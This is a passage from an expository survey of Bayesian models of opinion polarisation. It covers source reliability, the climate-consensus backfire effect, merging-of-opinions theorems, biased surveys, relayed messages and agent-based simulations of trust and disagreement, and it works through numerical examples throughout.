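The proof that a single message pulls the listener towards it assumed that her opinion of the source does not depend on whether the claim is true. If her opinion does depend on this, she has two average reliabilities, R₁ if the claim is true and R₀ if it is false, and the likelihood ratio for an assertion becomes R₁/(1 − R₀). The message pushes her away if R₁ + R₀ < 1.

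This dependence can protect a source as well as damage it. After the first message from the source that might mislead, Bob expected its reliability to be only 0.39 on average, but 0.81 if the first claim is true and 0.31 if it is false. Because the last two figures add up to 1.12, which is more than 1, he would move towards the first claim if the source checked it again and asserted it a second time. He would move away from an unrelated claim by the same source, because 0.39 is below 0.5.

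The same message can polarise people when some listeners think that a claim's supporters would be dishonest if it were false. *Rational Irrationality* (2016), by Cook and Lewandowsky, studies how people respond to being told that climate scientists agree about global warming. Its Bayesian network includes support for free markets, which influences both belief in climate change and trust in climate scientists. A small number of US conservatives became less convinced of global warming after hearing about the consensus, which the network, fitted to the experimental data, explained by active distrust of the scientists. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* describes the reasoning behind such a response, in which sceptics regard the information as fraudulent and take the supposed need for fraud as further evidence that the climate is not warming.

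Some invented numbers show how this can follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose honest scientists would announce overwhelming agreement with probability 0.6 if humans are warming the climate and 0.05 if they are not. Campaigning scientists would announce it with probability 0.95 whether or not humans are warming the climate. The announcement therefore favours the claim by 12 to 1 if the scientists are honest, and is no evidence either way if they are campaigners.

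One listener gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and thinks the scientists are 90 per cent likely to be honest whether or not it is true. For this listener, the announcement has a probability of 0.635 if the claim is true and 0.14 if it is false, a ratio of 4.5, so belief in the claim rises to 0.91. A second listener gives the claim a probability of 0.3. He also thinks the scientists are 90 per cent likely to be honest if the claim is true, but only 20 per cent likely if it is false, because he believes that only corruption could then explain a whole field's support for it. For him, the announcement has a probability of 0.635 if the claim is true and 0.77 if it is false, a ratio of 0.82, so his belief falls to 0.26.

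If the second listener had distrusted the scientists more overall, thinking them 20 per cent likely to be honest whether the claim was true or false, his belief would have risen slightly, to 0.33, instead of falling. The announcement lowers his belief because it suggests to him that the scientists are campaigning, and he thinks they would campaign mainly if the claim were false. He is wrong about the scientists, whose agreement rests on strong evidence, but his conclusion follows from his assumptions by Bayes' rule.

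Cook (2016), in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, reports that information about the scientific consensus increased acceptance of human-caused warming overall, and reduced it only among the small proportion of people with strong conservative beliefs. The network's explanation fits those people's responses, but the same responses could come from a listener who thinks climate scientists are wrong more often than right on any subject. Only a question about some other claim would distinguish the two explanations.

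### What Bayesians cannot do

Two Bayesians who agree on how probable each message is under each possible answer cannot polarise on a yes-or-no question. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, extend this to questions whose answers lie on a single scale, such as how well a child reads. One person's belief counts as higher than another's if, for every threshold on the scale, it gives at least as much probability to values above that threshold. Polarisation means that the higher belief moves higher and the lower one moves lower. The paper proves that this cannot happen to two Bayesians who give nonzero probability to the same values and agree on how probable each message is under each value.

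The proof starts with the lowest and highest values on the scale. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by the likelihood of the message at that value, divided by the average likelihood the person expected. For the lower belief to move down, its probability on the lowest value must not fall and its probability on the highest must not rise, so the message must be at least as likely at the lowest value as at the highest. For the higher belief to move up, the message must be at least as likely at the highest value as at the lowest. Both conditions can hold only if the two likelihoods are equal and match the average each person expected, in which case neither person's probability for either value changes. The same argument then applies to the next values inward, and so on across the scale, so neither belief moves.

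The theorem still allows people's average estimates to diverge. Suppose two people are unsure whether attendance at a fair will be low, middling or high, scored as 1, 2 and 3. The first assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Both then receive a reliable message that rules out middling attendance. The first person's average falls from 1.80 to 1.67 and the second's rises from 2.20 to 2.33, although they agree about what the message means. But the first person's probability of high attendance also rises, from 0.20 to 0.33, so their belief as a whole has not shifted downwards.

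Baliga and colleagues find an exception for people who dislike not knowing the probabilities involved (ambiguity aversion). They hedge their predictions, and to stick to the plan they made in advance for every possible message, they must depart from Bayes' rule when they update. Two such people with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs will polarise after a message that is equally probable under both answers, but not after the message that most strongly favours either answer.

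Alice and Bob are Bayesians who are uncertain about both the claim and the source, so they do not contradict the theorem. They agree on how probable a message is, given whether the claim is true and whether the source is good. Danenberg proves that any informative message must move two such people in the same direction on at least two complete descriptions of the world, the one that made the message most probable and the one that made it least probable. When the source that might mislead asserted the second claim, both Alice and Bob became more confident that the claim was true and the source good, and less confident that the claim was false and the source good. Bob's probability for the first combination rose from 0.13 to 0.24, but his belief in the claim fell because he thought it much more probable that the claim was false and the source bad.

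Danenberg also shows that people can polarise on every issue at once. For example, the issues might be economic policy and immigration, and the best policy on each may be liberal or conservative.

| Best policies | First voter before | First voter after | Second voter before | Second voter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on one, conservative on the other | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
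| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The voters learn only that the best policies on the two issues are either both liberal or both conservative. The first voter's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and the second voter's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Neither voter distrusts the message, and it favours neither side. They move apart because it links the issues, so each voter's leaning on one issue now supports the same leaning on the other.

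With two issues and two positions on each, essentially only this kind of message can keep the voters apart on both issues permanently. A message that the best policies are liberal on one issue and conservative on the other cannot do this. With more positions on each issue, other messages can, but only if they leave the extremes on each issue possible and don't point clearly to one side overall.

The first voter's probability that conservative policies are best on both issues has doubled from 1/8 to 1/4, as has the second voter's, so the two have not moved apart in every respect. Danenberg proves that no single message can make voters diverge on every set of outcomes that counts as "more conservative", including combinations of issues. Under a weaker definition, voters need only diverge on the chance that policies are conservative beyond given points on several issues at once. One message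 can cause this kind of divergence, but an endless series of them cannot. Surveys usually ask about each issue separately, so they would record the two voters as polarised on every issue.

### Conditions and outcomes

The table lists the conditions with examples. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are the two people's probabilities for the claim before and after the messages.

| Condition | One person | The other | Outcome |
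|---|---|---|---|
| One message; same trust, different beliefs about the claim | 0.90 → 0.94 | 0.10 → 0.15 | Parallel updating |
| One message; different trust, but both expect the source to be right more often than wrong | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.64 | Parallel updating; the gap can widen |
| One message; one person expects the source to be wrong more often than right | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.39 | Polarisation |
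| Two contradictory messages; sources equally trusted, with even-handed errors | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.10 | No change in the claim; trust in the sources diverges |
| Two contradictory messages; each person trusts a different source more | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.32 | Polarisation |
| One message; one person thinks the claim's supporters would be dishonest if it were false | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.30 → 0.26 | Polarisation |
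| One trusted message about a fact whose implications they dispute | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.21 | Polarisation without discounting |
| One question on a scale; agreed likelihoods (figures are average estimates) | 1.80 → 1.67 | 2.20 → 2.33 | Averages can diverge; whole beliefs cannot |
| Several issues; a trusted message that ties them together (figures are for the liberal policy on each issue) | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.25 | Polarisation on every issue, but not on every combination |

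## Whether more messages end the disagreement

Alice and Bob both started at 0.50 on a claim, and after four messages Alice was at 0.68 and Bob at 0.32. More messages may not bring them back into agreement. A classical theorem on the convergence of beliefs applies to forecasts of future messages, and people can agree on those while still disagreeing about the claim.

### What the merging theorem guarantees

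In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless series of events, such as the tosses of a coin. Each person has a probability for every way the whole series could go. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, both are certain that their forecasts of the rest of the series will converge. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart measure the distance between two people's beliefs as the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The theorem implies that this distance shrinks to zero.

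QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a sceptic who expects heads in 11 per cent of tosses and an optimist who expects heads in 89 per cent. The coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point.

The condition, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, is that the two people agree on which events are possible. This is demanding because it covers the whole infinite series of messages. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 50 per cent of the time, and another is certain that it does so 60 per cent of the time. Both think every finite run of tosses is possible, but each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, and no number of tosses will change either person's mind.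 Nielsen and Stewart prove that if two people agree only about which finite runs are possible, each must be certain that their beliefs will either converge or end up as far apart as they can be.

Doubt about a source need not break this condition, because Alice and Bob can still agree on which series of messages are possible. They will then come to agree on what the source will probably say next. But doubt undermines another premise, that the evidence would eventually settle the question. The evidence does settle it if everyone knows how reliable the source is, but if nobody knows, even an endless record of messages may leave the claim open.

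### A source that asserts the claim 70 per cent of the time

Suppose a source repeatedly checks one claim, with independent errors, and asserts it 70 per cent of the time. Either the claim is true and the source is right 70 per cent of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right only 30 per cent. Both explanations predict the same messages, however many the source sends.

Alice starts with a probability of 0.90 and Bob with 0.10, and both consider a reliability of 0.7 three times as plausible as 0.3. The whole series of messages then has a likelihood ratio of 3, however long it runs. Alice's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and Bob's from 1:9 to 1:3. The table compares this with what happens if both rule out a reliability below 0.5.

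| Messages (assertions) | Alice, 0.3 possible | Bob, 0.3 possible | Alice, 0.3 ruled out | Bob, 0.3 ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 (1) | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 10 (7) | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.996 | 0.77 |
| 100 (70) | 0.96 | 0.25 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

If the learners think the source's reliability could be 0.3, an endless series of its messages moves them only as far as a single message from a source known to be right 75 per cent of the time. Both move in the same direction and then stop, so they continue to disagree but do not polarise. If they rule out 0.3, their log-odds still differ by 4.39, as they did before, but the evidence grows without limit and outweighs that difference.

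A small doubt about the source also limits how much evidence its messages can provide, but the limit is higher. If Bob gave the lower reliability only one chance in a thousand, the whole series would multiply his odds on the claim by 999 and raise his belief to 0.99. Somebody with the same doubt who had given the claim one chance in ten thousand would get no higher than 0.09.

The possibility that a source misleads is not enough to cause this. Alice and Bob's original source was right 90 per cent of the time if good and 20 per cent if bad. A good source would therefore assert a true claim 90 per cent of the time, and a bad source would assert a false claim 80 per cent of the time. With enough messages, Alice and Bob can tell these two cases apart. If nine in ten messages assert the claim, Bob's belief rises from 0.10 to 0.51 after 50 messages and to 0.87 after 100. But this works only because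 he is sure that a bad source is right 20 per cent of the time and not, say, 10.

### How little doubt is enough

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study listeners who are not sure of such figures. Their theorem assumes a finite number of possible answers and of possible messages. Two people hear all the same messages, and each gives every answer some chance. Given the answer, the messages arrive independently with fixed frequencies that neither person knows. Each person spreads a continuous probability density over all the possible frequencies and rules none of them out. For a yes-or-no claim, their final beliefs then follow from

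final odds = starting odds × f(share | true) / f(share | false)

where "share" is the long-run proportion of messages that assert the claim, and f is how plausible the person found that share beforehand. The 3 in the example is a ratio of this kind. Because the ratio is finite, nobody reaches certainty, and two people's final beliefs will match only by coincidence.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the remaining disagreement need not be negligible even when both people are nearly sure how reliable the source is. For any model in which both people know the frequencies exactly, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to that model under which both are almost certain that their final opinions will differ by more than some fixed amount.

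A numerical example illustrates the construction in their proof. Alice is 99.9 per cent sure that the source's reliability is within half a percentage point of 70 per cent. Bob is equally sure that it is within half a point of 72 per cent. Each spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent of their probability evenly over every possible reliability. The source asserts the claim 70 per cent of the time.

| Messages heard | Alice | Bob |
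|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | above 0.999 | 0.11 |
| Without end | above 0.999 | 0.10 |

At first, 70 per cent looks to Bob much like 72, so he becomes convinced. After many thousands of messages, he can see that the share is not what he expected from the source, whether the claim is true or false. He concludes that this must be one of the odd sources that could have any reliability. For such a source, a share of 70 per cent is as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so he returns to his starting belief. Before hearing any messages, Alice and Bob were each almost certain that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

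The theorem shows that such beliefs exist, but Bob's are peculiar, since a shortfall of two points makes him give up on a source he had trusted. The disagreement also reappears only after more than 10,000 independent checks of a single claim, and few real disputes involve that many. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they diverge.

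For smoother beliefs about a source's reliability, the outcome depends on how quickly the tails fall off. Suppose Alice and Bob both start by giving a claim a probability of 0.5, and Alice expects a reliability of about 0.6 and Bob one of about 0.8. The claim is true, the source asserts it 60 per cent of the time, and Alice becomes certain of it. That share is 0.2 away from what Bob expects if the claim is true and 0.4 away from what he expects if it is false. If the density of his belief about reliability falls with the square of the distance from its centre, as a Cauchy curve does in its tails, the observed share is four times as plausible if the claim is true, and the probability he gives the claim settles at 0.80. Narrowing the curve does not change this, because it lowers both densities in proportion. With a normal curve and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is about 400 and rises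 as the curve narrows, so he and Alice come to agree.

Heavy tails arise naturally when someone assumes a normal curve but is unsure of its width, as a listener may well be if she does not know how far wrong her estimate of a source could be. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that reasonable people lose faith in sources whose messages become too uniform. For example, radioactive traces at three sites would suggest that a country had a secret weapons programme, but traces at every site would suggest faulty measurements.

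### A slant that averaging cannot remove

The same problem affects estimates on a scale. In Suen (2025), *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, each message is the true value plus a constant bias plus random error. The random errors average out, so listeners eventually learn the sum of the truth and the bias, but never the two separately. Each listener ends at

final estimate = starting estimate + K × (long-run average − average she expected)

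where K is the covariance of the truth with the sum, divided by the variance of the sum, both according to her starting beliefs.

Suppose Alice thinks that 60 per cent of the town's residents have been inside the museum and Bob thinks 40 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The museum publishes endless surveys that average 55 per cent. Both expect the surveys to be unbiased but allow for a bias with a standard deviation of 5 points, which makes K equal to 0.8. Alice ends at 56 per cent and Bob at 52. She concludes that the surveys are one point too low, and he concludes that they are three points too high. Alice and Bob would still disagree even if the surveys were unbiased, because neither can be sure of it.

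The gap can also widen. Suppose both suspect that the museum inflates its figures most when few residents have visited. If the standard deviation is 5 points for the truth and 10 for the bias, with a correlation of −0.8 between them, K is −1/3. Alice, who had expected a figure above 55 per cent, moves up to 62 per cent, and Bob moves down to 35. Suen calls this "defiant learning". It requires a strong suspicion that the bias is negatively correlated with the truth, and ordinary doubt about bias leaves people closer together than they began.

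### Trust that settles in the wrong place

These listeners made no mistakes in their reasoning, but small mistakes can cause larger and equally lasting disagreements. Gentzkow and colleagues model an example, in which learners judge outlets by their own reasoning. If a learner's reasoning is unbiased and she knows how accurate it is, her trust in each outlet settles at the right level.

The learner who leans slightly conservative judged a conservative outlet perfectly accurate. A second learner, who leans equally slightly the other way, puts the same outlet's accuracy at 0.2, because its reports match his conclusions with a correlation of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the first learner. Both correctly put a neutral outlet's accuracy at 0.8, but the first learner ranks it below the conservative outlet.

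More topics make each learner surer of these judgements without correcting them. It takes about 400 topics to distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from zero, so the learners need a long record to form a firm opinion of an outlet, and that opinion is wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues show that reading outlets from every side may leave the disagreement unchanged or increase it. Disagreement generally stays small if everybody follows the same unbiased outlet.

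Their result depends on learners being certain that their own reasoning has little or no bias. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence that people underestimate their own biases. The theory also fits a 2020 survey, cited by Gentzkow and colleagues, in which 75 per cent of conservative Republicans trusted Fox News and 77 per cent of liberal Democrats distrusted it, although a survey taken at one time cannot show how the difference arose.

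Cheng and Hsiaw's listeners, who count each message twice, also end up with lasting polarisation. An invented example shows how much the order of messages can then matter. Two people each give a claim a 0.5 chance of being true and give each of two experts a 0.6 chance of being good, where good and bad mean the same as for Alice and Bob's original source. One expert always asserts the claim and the other always denies it. The first person hears the assertion first in every pair of messages, and the second hears the denial first. After each message, both people revise their trust in the expert and then their belief in the claim, and they remember only their latest levels of trust and belief.

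Their beliefs are 0.56 and 0.44 after one pair of messages, 0.74 and 0.26 after two, and 0.95 and 0.05 after three. An exact Bayesian would return to 0.5 after every pair. The listener who heard the assertion first was already inclined to believe it when the denial came, so she trusted the expert who denied it less, and each further pair reinforced the difference.

### Messages passed from person to person

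Even when the original sources are good, listeners may be unable to judge how much a message was garbled as people passed it on. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2019) describes a tweet about a "street style shooting" at Oxford Circus in London, where a company was filming a commercial. Within minutes, other users had turned it into a report of gunfire.

In one model, a yes-or-no message passes through a chain of people, each of whom may invert it. If each person inverts one message in ten, the message is right 55 per cent of the time after ten relays and 50.6 per cent after twenty. A listener who knows this can still learn the truth from enough independent chains, but she needs roughly 90 chains of ten relays or 7,500 chains of twenty.

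The table shows the proportion of messages that arrive as "yes" after twenty relays if people are slightly more inclined to change a "no" to a "yes" than the reverse.

| Chance that a relay turns "no" into "yes" | Chance that it turns "yes" into "no" | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 11% | 10% | 52.8% | 51.9% |

Whether the claim is true changes the proportion of "yes" messages by about one percentage point, but the slight preference for "yes" changes it by more than two. A listener who hears "yes" 52 per cent of the time cannot tell which effect she is seeing unless she knows the two rates very precisely. In *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2023) prove that if she has any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, her belief returns to where it started as the chains get longer,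 even if she hears from infinitely many original sources.

This produces disagreement between people who began with the same beliefs about everything. People close to the original sources learn the truth, while those further away learn little. The 2019 version of the work finds a similar effect when a few people pass on their preferred message whatever they hear, and the listener does not know exactly how many such people there are. Limits on forwarding, which WhatsApp has adopted, restore some learning because they raise the proportion of messages that have passed through only a few people.

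### What restores agreement

Checking a source's other claims can show how reliable it is when repetition of the disputed claim cannot. Suppose the source that asserts the disputed claim 70 per cent of the time was also right about fourteen of twenty other matters whose truth later came out. That record multiplies the odds that its reliability is 0.7 rather than 0.3 by about 880. Bob's final belief in the disputed claim is then 0.997 instead of 0.25. This assumes that the source is as reliable on the disputed claim as on the checked ones, which is not true of a newspaper that slants only what its readers cannot check.

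Listeners can also check sources against each other without learning the truth about anything. If two sources err independently and are equally reliable whether a claim is true or false, their reliabilities r₁ and r₂ satisfy

2 × (proportion of claims on which they agree) − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

Suppose source A agrees with B on 66 per cent of claims and with C on 66 per cent, and B and C agree on 58 per cent. Solving the three equations for the reliabilities of A, B and C gives either 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 or 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Two listeners who both think at least one source is right more often than wrong can discard the second solution, and will then agree about how reliable each source is.

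The method fails if the sources' errors are linked because the sources copy each other or share a slant. Gentzkow and colleagues' learners overlook such a link when they treat their own reasoning as an independent check on an outlet that leans the same way. When messages are relayed, a listener who can tell how many people each one has passed through can also estimate how people alter messages, by comparing those relayed different numbers of times.

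An agreed upper limit on a source's error also limits how far learners can disagree. Ruling out a reliability below 0.5 was enough to bring Alice and Bob to the same conclusion about the disputed claim. If they had agreed that the museum's surveys could be off by at most 3 points, their final estimates would both have been between 52 and 58 per cent.

More messages can lead listeners to agree on the wrong answer if they misjudge the source's reliability. Suppose two listeners are certain that a source is right 70 per cent of the time, and it keeps asserting a claim 55 per cent of the time. Both will become certain that the claim is true and attribute the shortfall to chance, however many messages they hear. But if the source is in fact right only 45 per cent of the time, the claim is false.

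## What happens in groups of such learners

Alice, Bob and the tourist had no influence on the sources they listened to. In a group, people influence each other, so an opinion can return to the person who started it. Suppose the guide is 80 per cent sure that the museum opens on Mondays and tells three colleagues, who later repeat it to her. If she treats them as independent witnesses, each with an error rate of 0.2, her belief rises to 0.996, although nobody has gained any new evidence.

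A careful Bayesian would work out where each colleague's opinion came from. Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, doubt that anyone can do this in a large network, because it would mean considering every route by which each piece of information might have arrived. In their summary of the theory, groups that manage it tend to reach consensus, even when people talk mostly to others like themselves, provided that some chain of contacts links everyone. Simulated groups consist of simpler learners, so when one splits, the cause may be either the suspicion of garbling or the simplified way its members learn.

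### Neighbours who count every choice again

In Martins's 2007 model, an agent's log-odds shift by the same amount each time it sees a neighbour make a choice. Martins reports that when agents with moderate opinions interact on a grid, they form blocks that favour different options. Agents inside a block keep seeing neighbours who agree with them, so their opinions become extreme, and the boundaries between the blocks stop moving.

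All the agents assume the same error rate, so differences in trust do not cause this split. The agents hear different messages, and they treat a neighbour's hundredth choice as new evidence. An agent in the middle of a block can collect 500 steps in its own favour from four neighbours. If it counted each neighbour once, at a reliability of 0.7, its belief would rise from 0.50 to 0.97 and stop there.

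Martins also let agents announce their exact probabilities, with each listener adding the speaker's log-odds to its own. Blocks still formed, but their boundaries kept moving, and in simulations with 1,024 agents one option always won in the end. Sharing probabilities therefore produced a consensus instead of a frozen split. The agents became extremely certain, with log-odds of around 10²¹⁵, but the consensus had no more evidence behind it than the split.

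### Estimates on a scale and bounded confidence

Martins simulated 10,000 agents whose starting estimates of a number were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agents met in random pairs, told each other their estimates, and revised them by his rule for speakers who may be guessing. In the basic version, each agent's uncertainty, σ, never changed. The population settled into seven opinions at σ = 0.02, but reached a single opinion at σ = 0.1 and every higher value. Raising the probability that a speaker is informed from 0.7 to 0.99 made only a minor difference. If the agents did not suspect anyone of guessing, they would average their estimates and always converge.

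Several stable groups can also survive in bounded confidence models, where people ignore anyone whose opinion differs from their own by more than a set distance. That distance controls how many groups remain. In Martins's model, σ controls the number of groups in the same way. At σ = 0.02, an agent thinks a speaker is more likely to be guessing than informed if their estimates differ by more than 0.055. At σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.21.

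Seven evenly spaced opinions would be about 0.14 apart. At that distance, with σ at 0.02, an agent gives a speaker roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of being informed. Two neighbouring groups would eventually merge, but only after around a billion meetings per agent, which is more than a person could have in a lifetime.

The agents' memory affects their beliefs as much as their doubts about their sources do. The tourist moved from 0.40 to 0.79 after hearing 0.9 from six residents because she kept track of every possibility. The table compares her with two listeners who have the same doubts about the residents but simpler memories. The first keeps only a mean and a variance after each answer, and the second, like Martins's agents, updates only the mean.

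| Residents who have said 0.9 | Remembers every possibility | Keeps a mean and a variance | Updates only the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A Bayesian with full memory who joined the population of seven opinions would notice that the people she took for guessers kept giving the same few numbers. Since guesses would scatter, she would have to reconsider whether these people were guessing. Martins's agents cannot notice this because they forget each answer after using it.

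Martins then let the agents update their uncertainty as well, so each kept a mean and a variance. In one run most estimates ended close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.007, but a few stayed as far out as 0.26 and 0.60. Each conversation with someone who agrees can halve an agent's variance, and a more confident agent dismisses others over smaller differences. In a longer run with 20,000 agents, the average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to 0.000016. At that level, an agent ignores anyone whose estimate is more than about 0.00007 from its own. The agents nearly agreed but could no longer learn. Martins calls this stubbornness and distinguishes it from extremism.

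The agents became more certain than their information justified. If all 20,000 had started with independent information and pooled it perfectly, their uncertainty would have been 0.1/√20,000, or about 0.0007, which is 44 times larger than the uncertainty they reached. They became overconfident because they treated every conversation as new information, even when the other agent had already absorbed their views.

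In his framework paper, Martins gave each agent a separate record of how likely each other agent was to be informed. Forty agents with σ = 0.06 ended up with two opinions, complete trust between agents who shared an opinion, and no trust between agents who did not. The spread of opinions was about the same as when the agents kept no records. In this model, divided trust is a by-product of divided opinion, because the distance between two agents' opinions affects their influence on each other far more than their records do.

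### Scientists who discount colleagues by distance in belief

Groups can also split when their members share data and not just opinions. In *Scientific Polarization*, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall simulate communities of 2 to 20 scientists who choose repeatedly between two options, such as an established medical treatment and a new one. The established treatment works half the time. The scientists know that the new one is either somewhat better or somewhat worse, and in fact it is better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it and report the results to everyone. Those who favour the old one learn nothing from using it, since they already know how often it works.

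The reported data are always accurate, but a listener doubts them more the further the speaker's belief is from her own. Let d be the distance between their beliefs and P(E) the probability she gave to the data before hearing the report. Then

confidence that the data are real = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

Her new belief is the average of what she would believe if the data were real and what she would believe if they were not, weighted by this confidence (Jeffrey's rule). When m × d reaches 1, her confidence equals P(E). The report then has no effect on her belief, because a Bayesian's present belief is already the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

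One scientist therefore stops listening to another when their beliefs differ by 1/m or more, where m is the multiplier. Two beliefs cannot differ by more than 1, so when m is 1 or less nobody stops listening completely, and every community eventually agrees. Agreement took two or three times as long at m = 1 as with full trust. At m = 1.1, a scientist whose belief in the new treatment is 0.04 ignores a colleague whose belief is 0.99. At m = 2, scientists ignore anyone whose belief differs from theirs by 0.5 or more.

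In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, two scientists give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 that a new treatment is better than the old one. The optimist tests it on ten patients and it works for seven. This raises the optimist's belief to 0.88 and the sceptic's to 0.45. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so the sceptic will trust the next report less. With m = 2, she still gives the optimist's reports some weight, and another seven successes in ten would raise her belief just past one half, after which she would start testing the treatment herself. Had she started at 0.2, the first report would have raised her belief only to 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61. She would then ignore the optimist from that point on, even though the report had moved both of them towards the truth.

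O'Connor and Weatherall ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Across all settings, 40 per cent of the communities agreed on the better treatment, 10 per cent agreed on the worse one, and 50 per cent split. They counted a community as split even if it had only one permanent dissenter. The percentages also depend on which settings they chose to try. Splits became more common as m rose, and slightly more common in larger communities, which are more likely to include at least one firm sceptic. Splits were rarer when the difference between the treatments was clearer. When communities split, a higher m left more scientists favouring the worse treatment.

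In a second version, O'Connor and Weatherall removed the limit of 1 on m × d. A scientist who is far enough from a colleague then updates against the data, treating a favourable report as a sign that the results were really unfavourable, as Bob did with a source he expected to be wrong more often than right. Sceptics who ignore their colleagues keep whatever belief below one half they hold, while those who update against them drift below 0.01. Splits were slightly more common than in the first version, and more scientists usually ended up with the wrong belief, because updating against distant colleagues could outweigh what a scientist learned from moderate ones.

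O'Connor and Weatherall show that Bayes' rule could produce this way of discounting in a listener with suitable beliefs about when a colleague would report false data, though they do not claim that it is fully rational. Such a listener would ignore a colleague completely only if she were certain that the colleague's reports were worthless. If she allowed any chance that they were honest, enough of them would eventually shift her belief. A lasting split in this model therefore depends on the hard cut-off, whereas gradual discounting only delays agreement.

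### Agents who think a source may mislead them

The scientists' distrust depends only on the distance between two beliefs. In Laputa, a simulation program that Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed at Lund University, agents use what they hear to learn whom to trust. They discuss one claim, sometimes investigate it themselves, and tell each other that it is true or false. Each agent keeps a probability distribution over how reliable each source is, from 0 to 1. As with Alice and Bob, an agent's response to a message depends on the average reliability it expects from the source. If that average is below one half, the agent treats the message as evidence for the opposite.

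Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, describes his earlier simulations of groups whose members discussed a claim but gathered no new evidence about it. When the agents mostly trusted each other and on average leaned slightly towards the claim, nearly all of them were certain of it after ten rounds. Groups split when agents trusted others who gave false reports or distrusted others who told the truth.

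Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, simulated 285 kinds of group, each with 50 agents who could also make enquiries that were right about 60 per cent of the time on average. Every kind of group split to some degree, and most split as far as possible, into one camp certain of the truth and another certain of a falsehood.

Pallavicini and colleagues tested several explanations for the split. When they stopped the agents from updating their trust, the groups still split, but more slowly. Groups with fewer connections between agents split too. To test whether agents were counting evidence twice, the researchers required each agent to make a new enquiry before speaking again, and the groups still split completely. That rules out plain repetition. But an agent that makes one enquiry and then speaks is still mostly passing on an opinion it formed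 in earlier conversations, perhaps with the same listener. Laputa's agents treat all their sources as independent, so they would count much of the same evidence again.

Pallavicini and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to respond to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well they are reasoning. Agents who learn that equally capable people disagree with them should become less sure of their own enquiries. Olsson replies that groups also split when nobody makes enquiries, so less trust in enquiries could not have prevented the split. He argues that groups split because the agents judge a source by whether its messages match what they expected, and because they allow for the possibility that a source is systematically wrong.

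His example shows how this works and where Laputa departs from Bayes' rule. Mary gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and John gives it 0.25. They hear a source assert it repeatedly, and both initially expect the source to be right half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first message leaves their probabilities for the claim unchanged, but it raises the reliability Mary expects to 0.51 and lowers the one John expects to 0.49. The second message therefore raises Mary's probability for the claim to 0.757 and lowers John's to 0.243, and every further message pushes them further apart.

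An exact Bayesian in Mary's or John's place would never change their belief in the claim. Mary and John find reliabilities equally far above and below one half equally plausible, so for such a learner the source's assertions never count for or against the claim, however many there are. The beliefs of Laputa's agents diverge because, after each message, the agents treat the claim and the source's reliability as independent. Mary trusts the source more only because she already believed the claim, and she then uses that trust as new support for it. Bob made the same mistake when he kept only a summary of his beliefs.

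Olsson also considers a case in which Mary starts by expecting a reliability of 0.54 and John 0.46. A single message then drives them apart, as it would under exact Bayesian updating. If the source kept repeating itself, an exact Bayesian with Mary's beliefs would approach 0.994, and one with John's would approach 0.006. Olsson's explanation therefore holds for people who already differ over whether a source is right more often than wrong. When they start with the same neutral opinion of the source, the simplification causes the polarisation.

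### Many issues and two hostile camps

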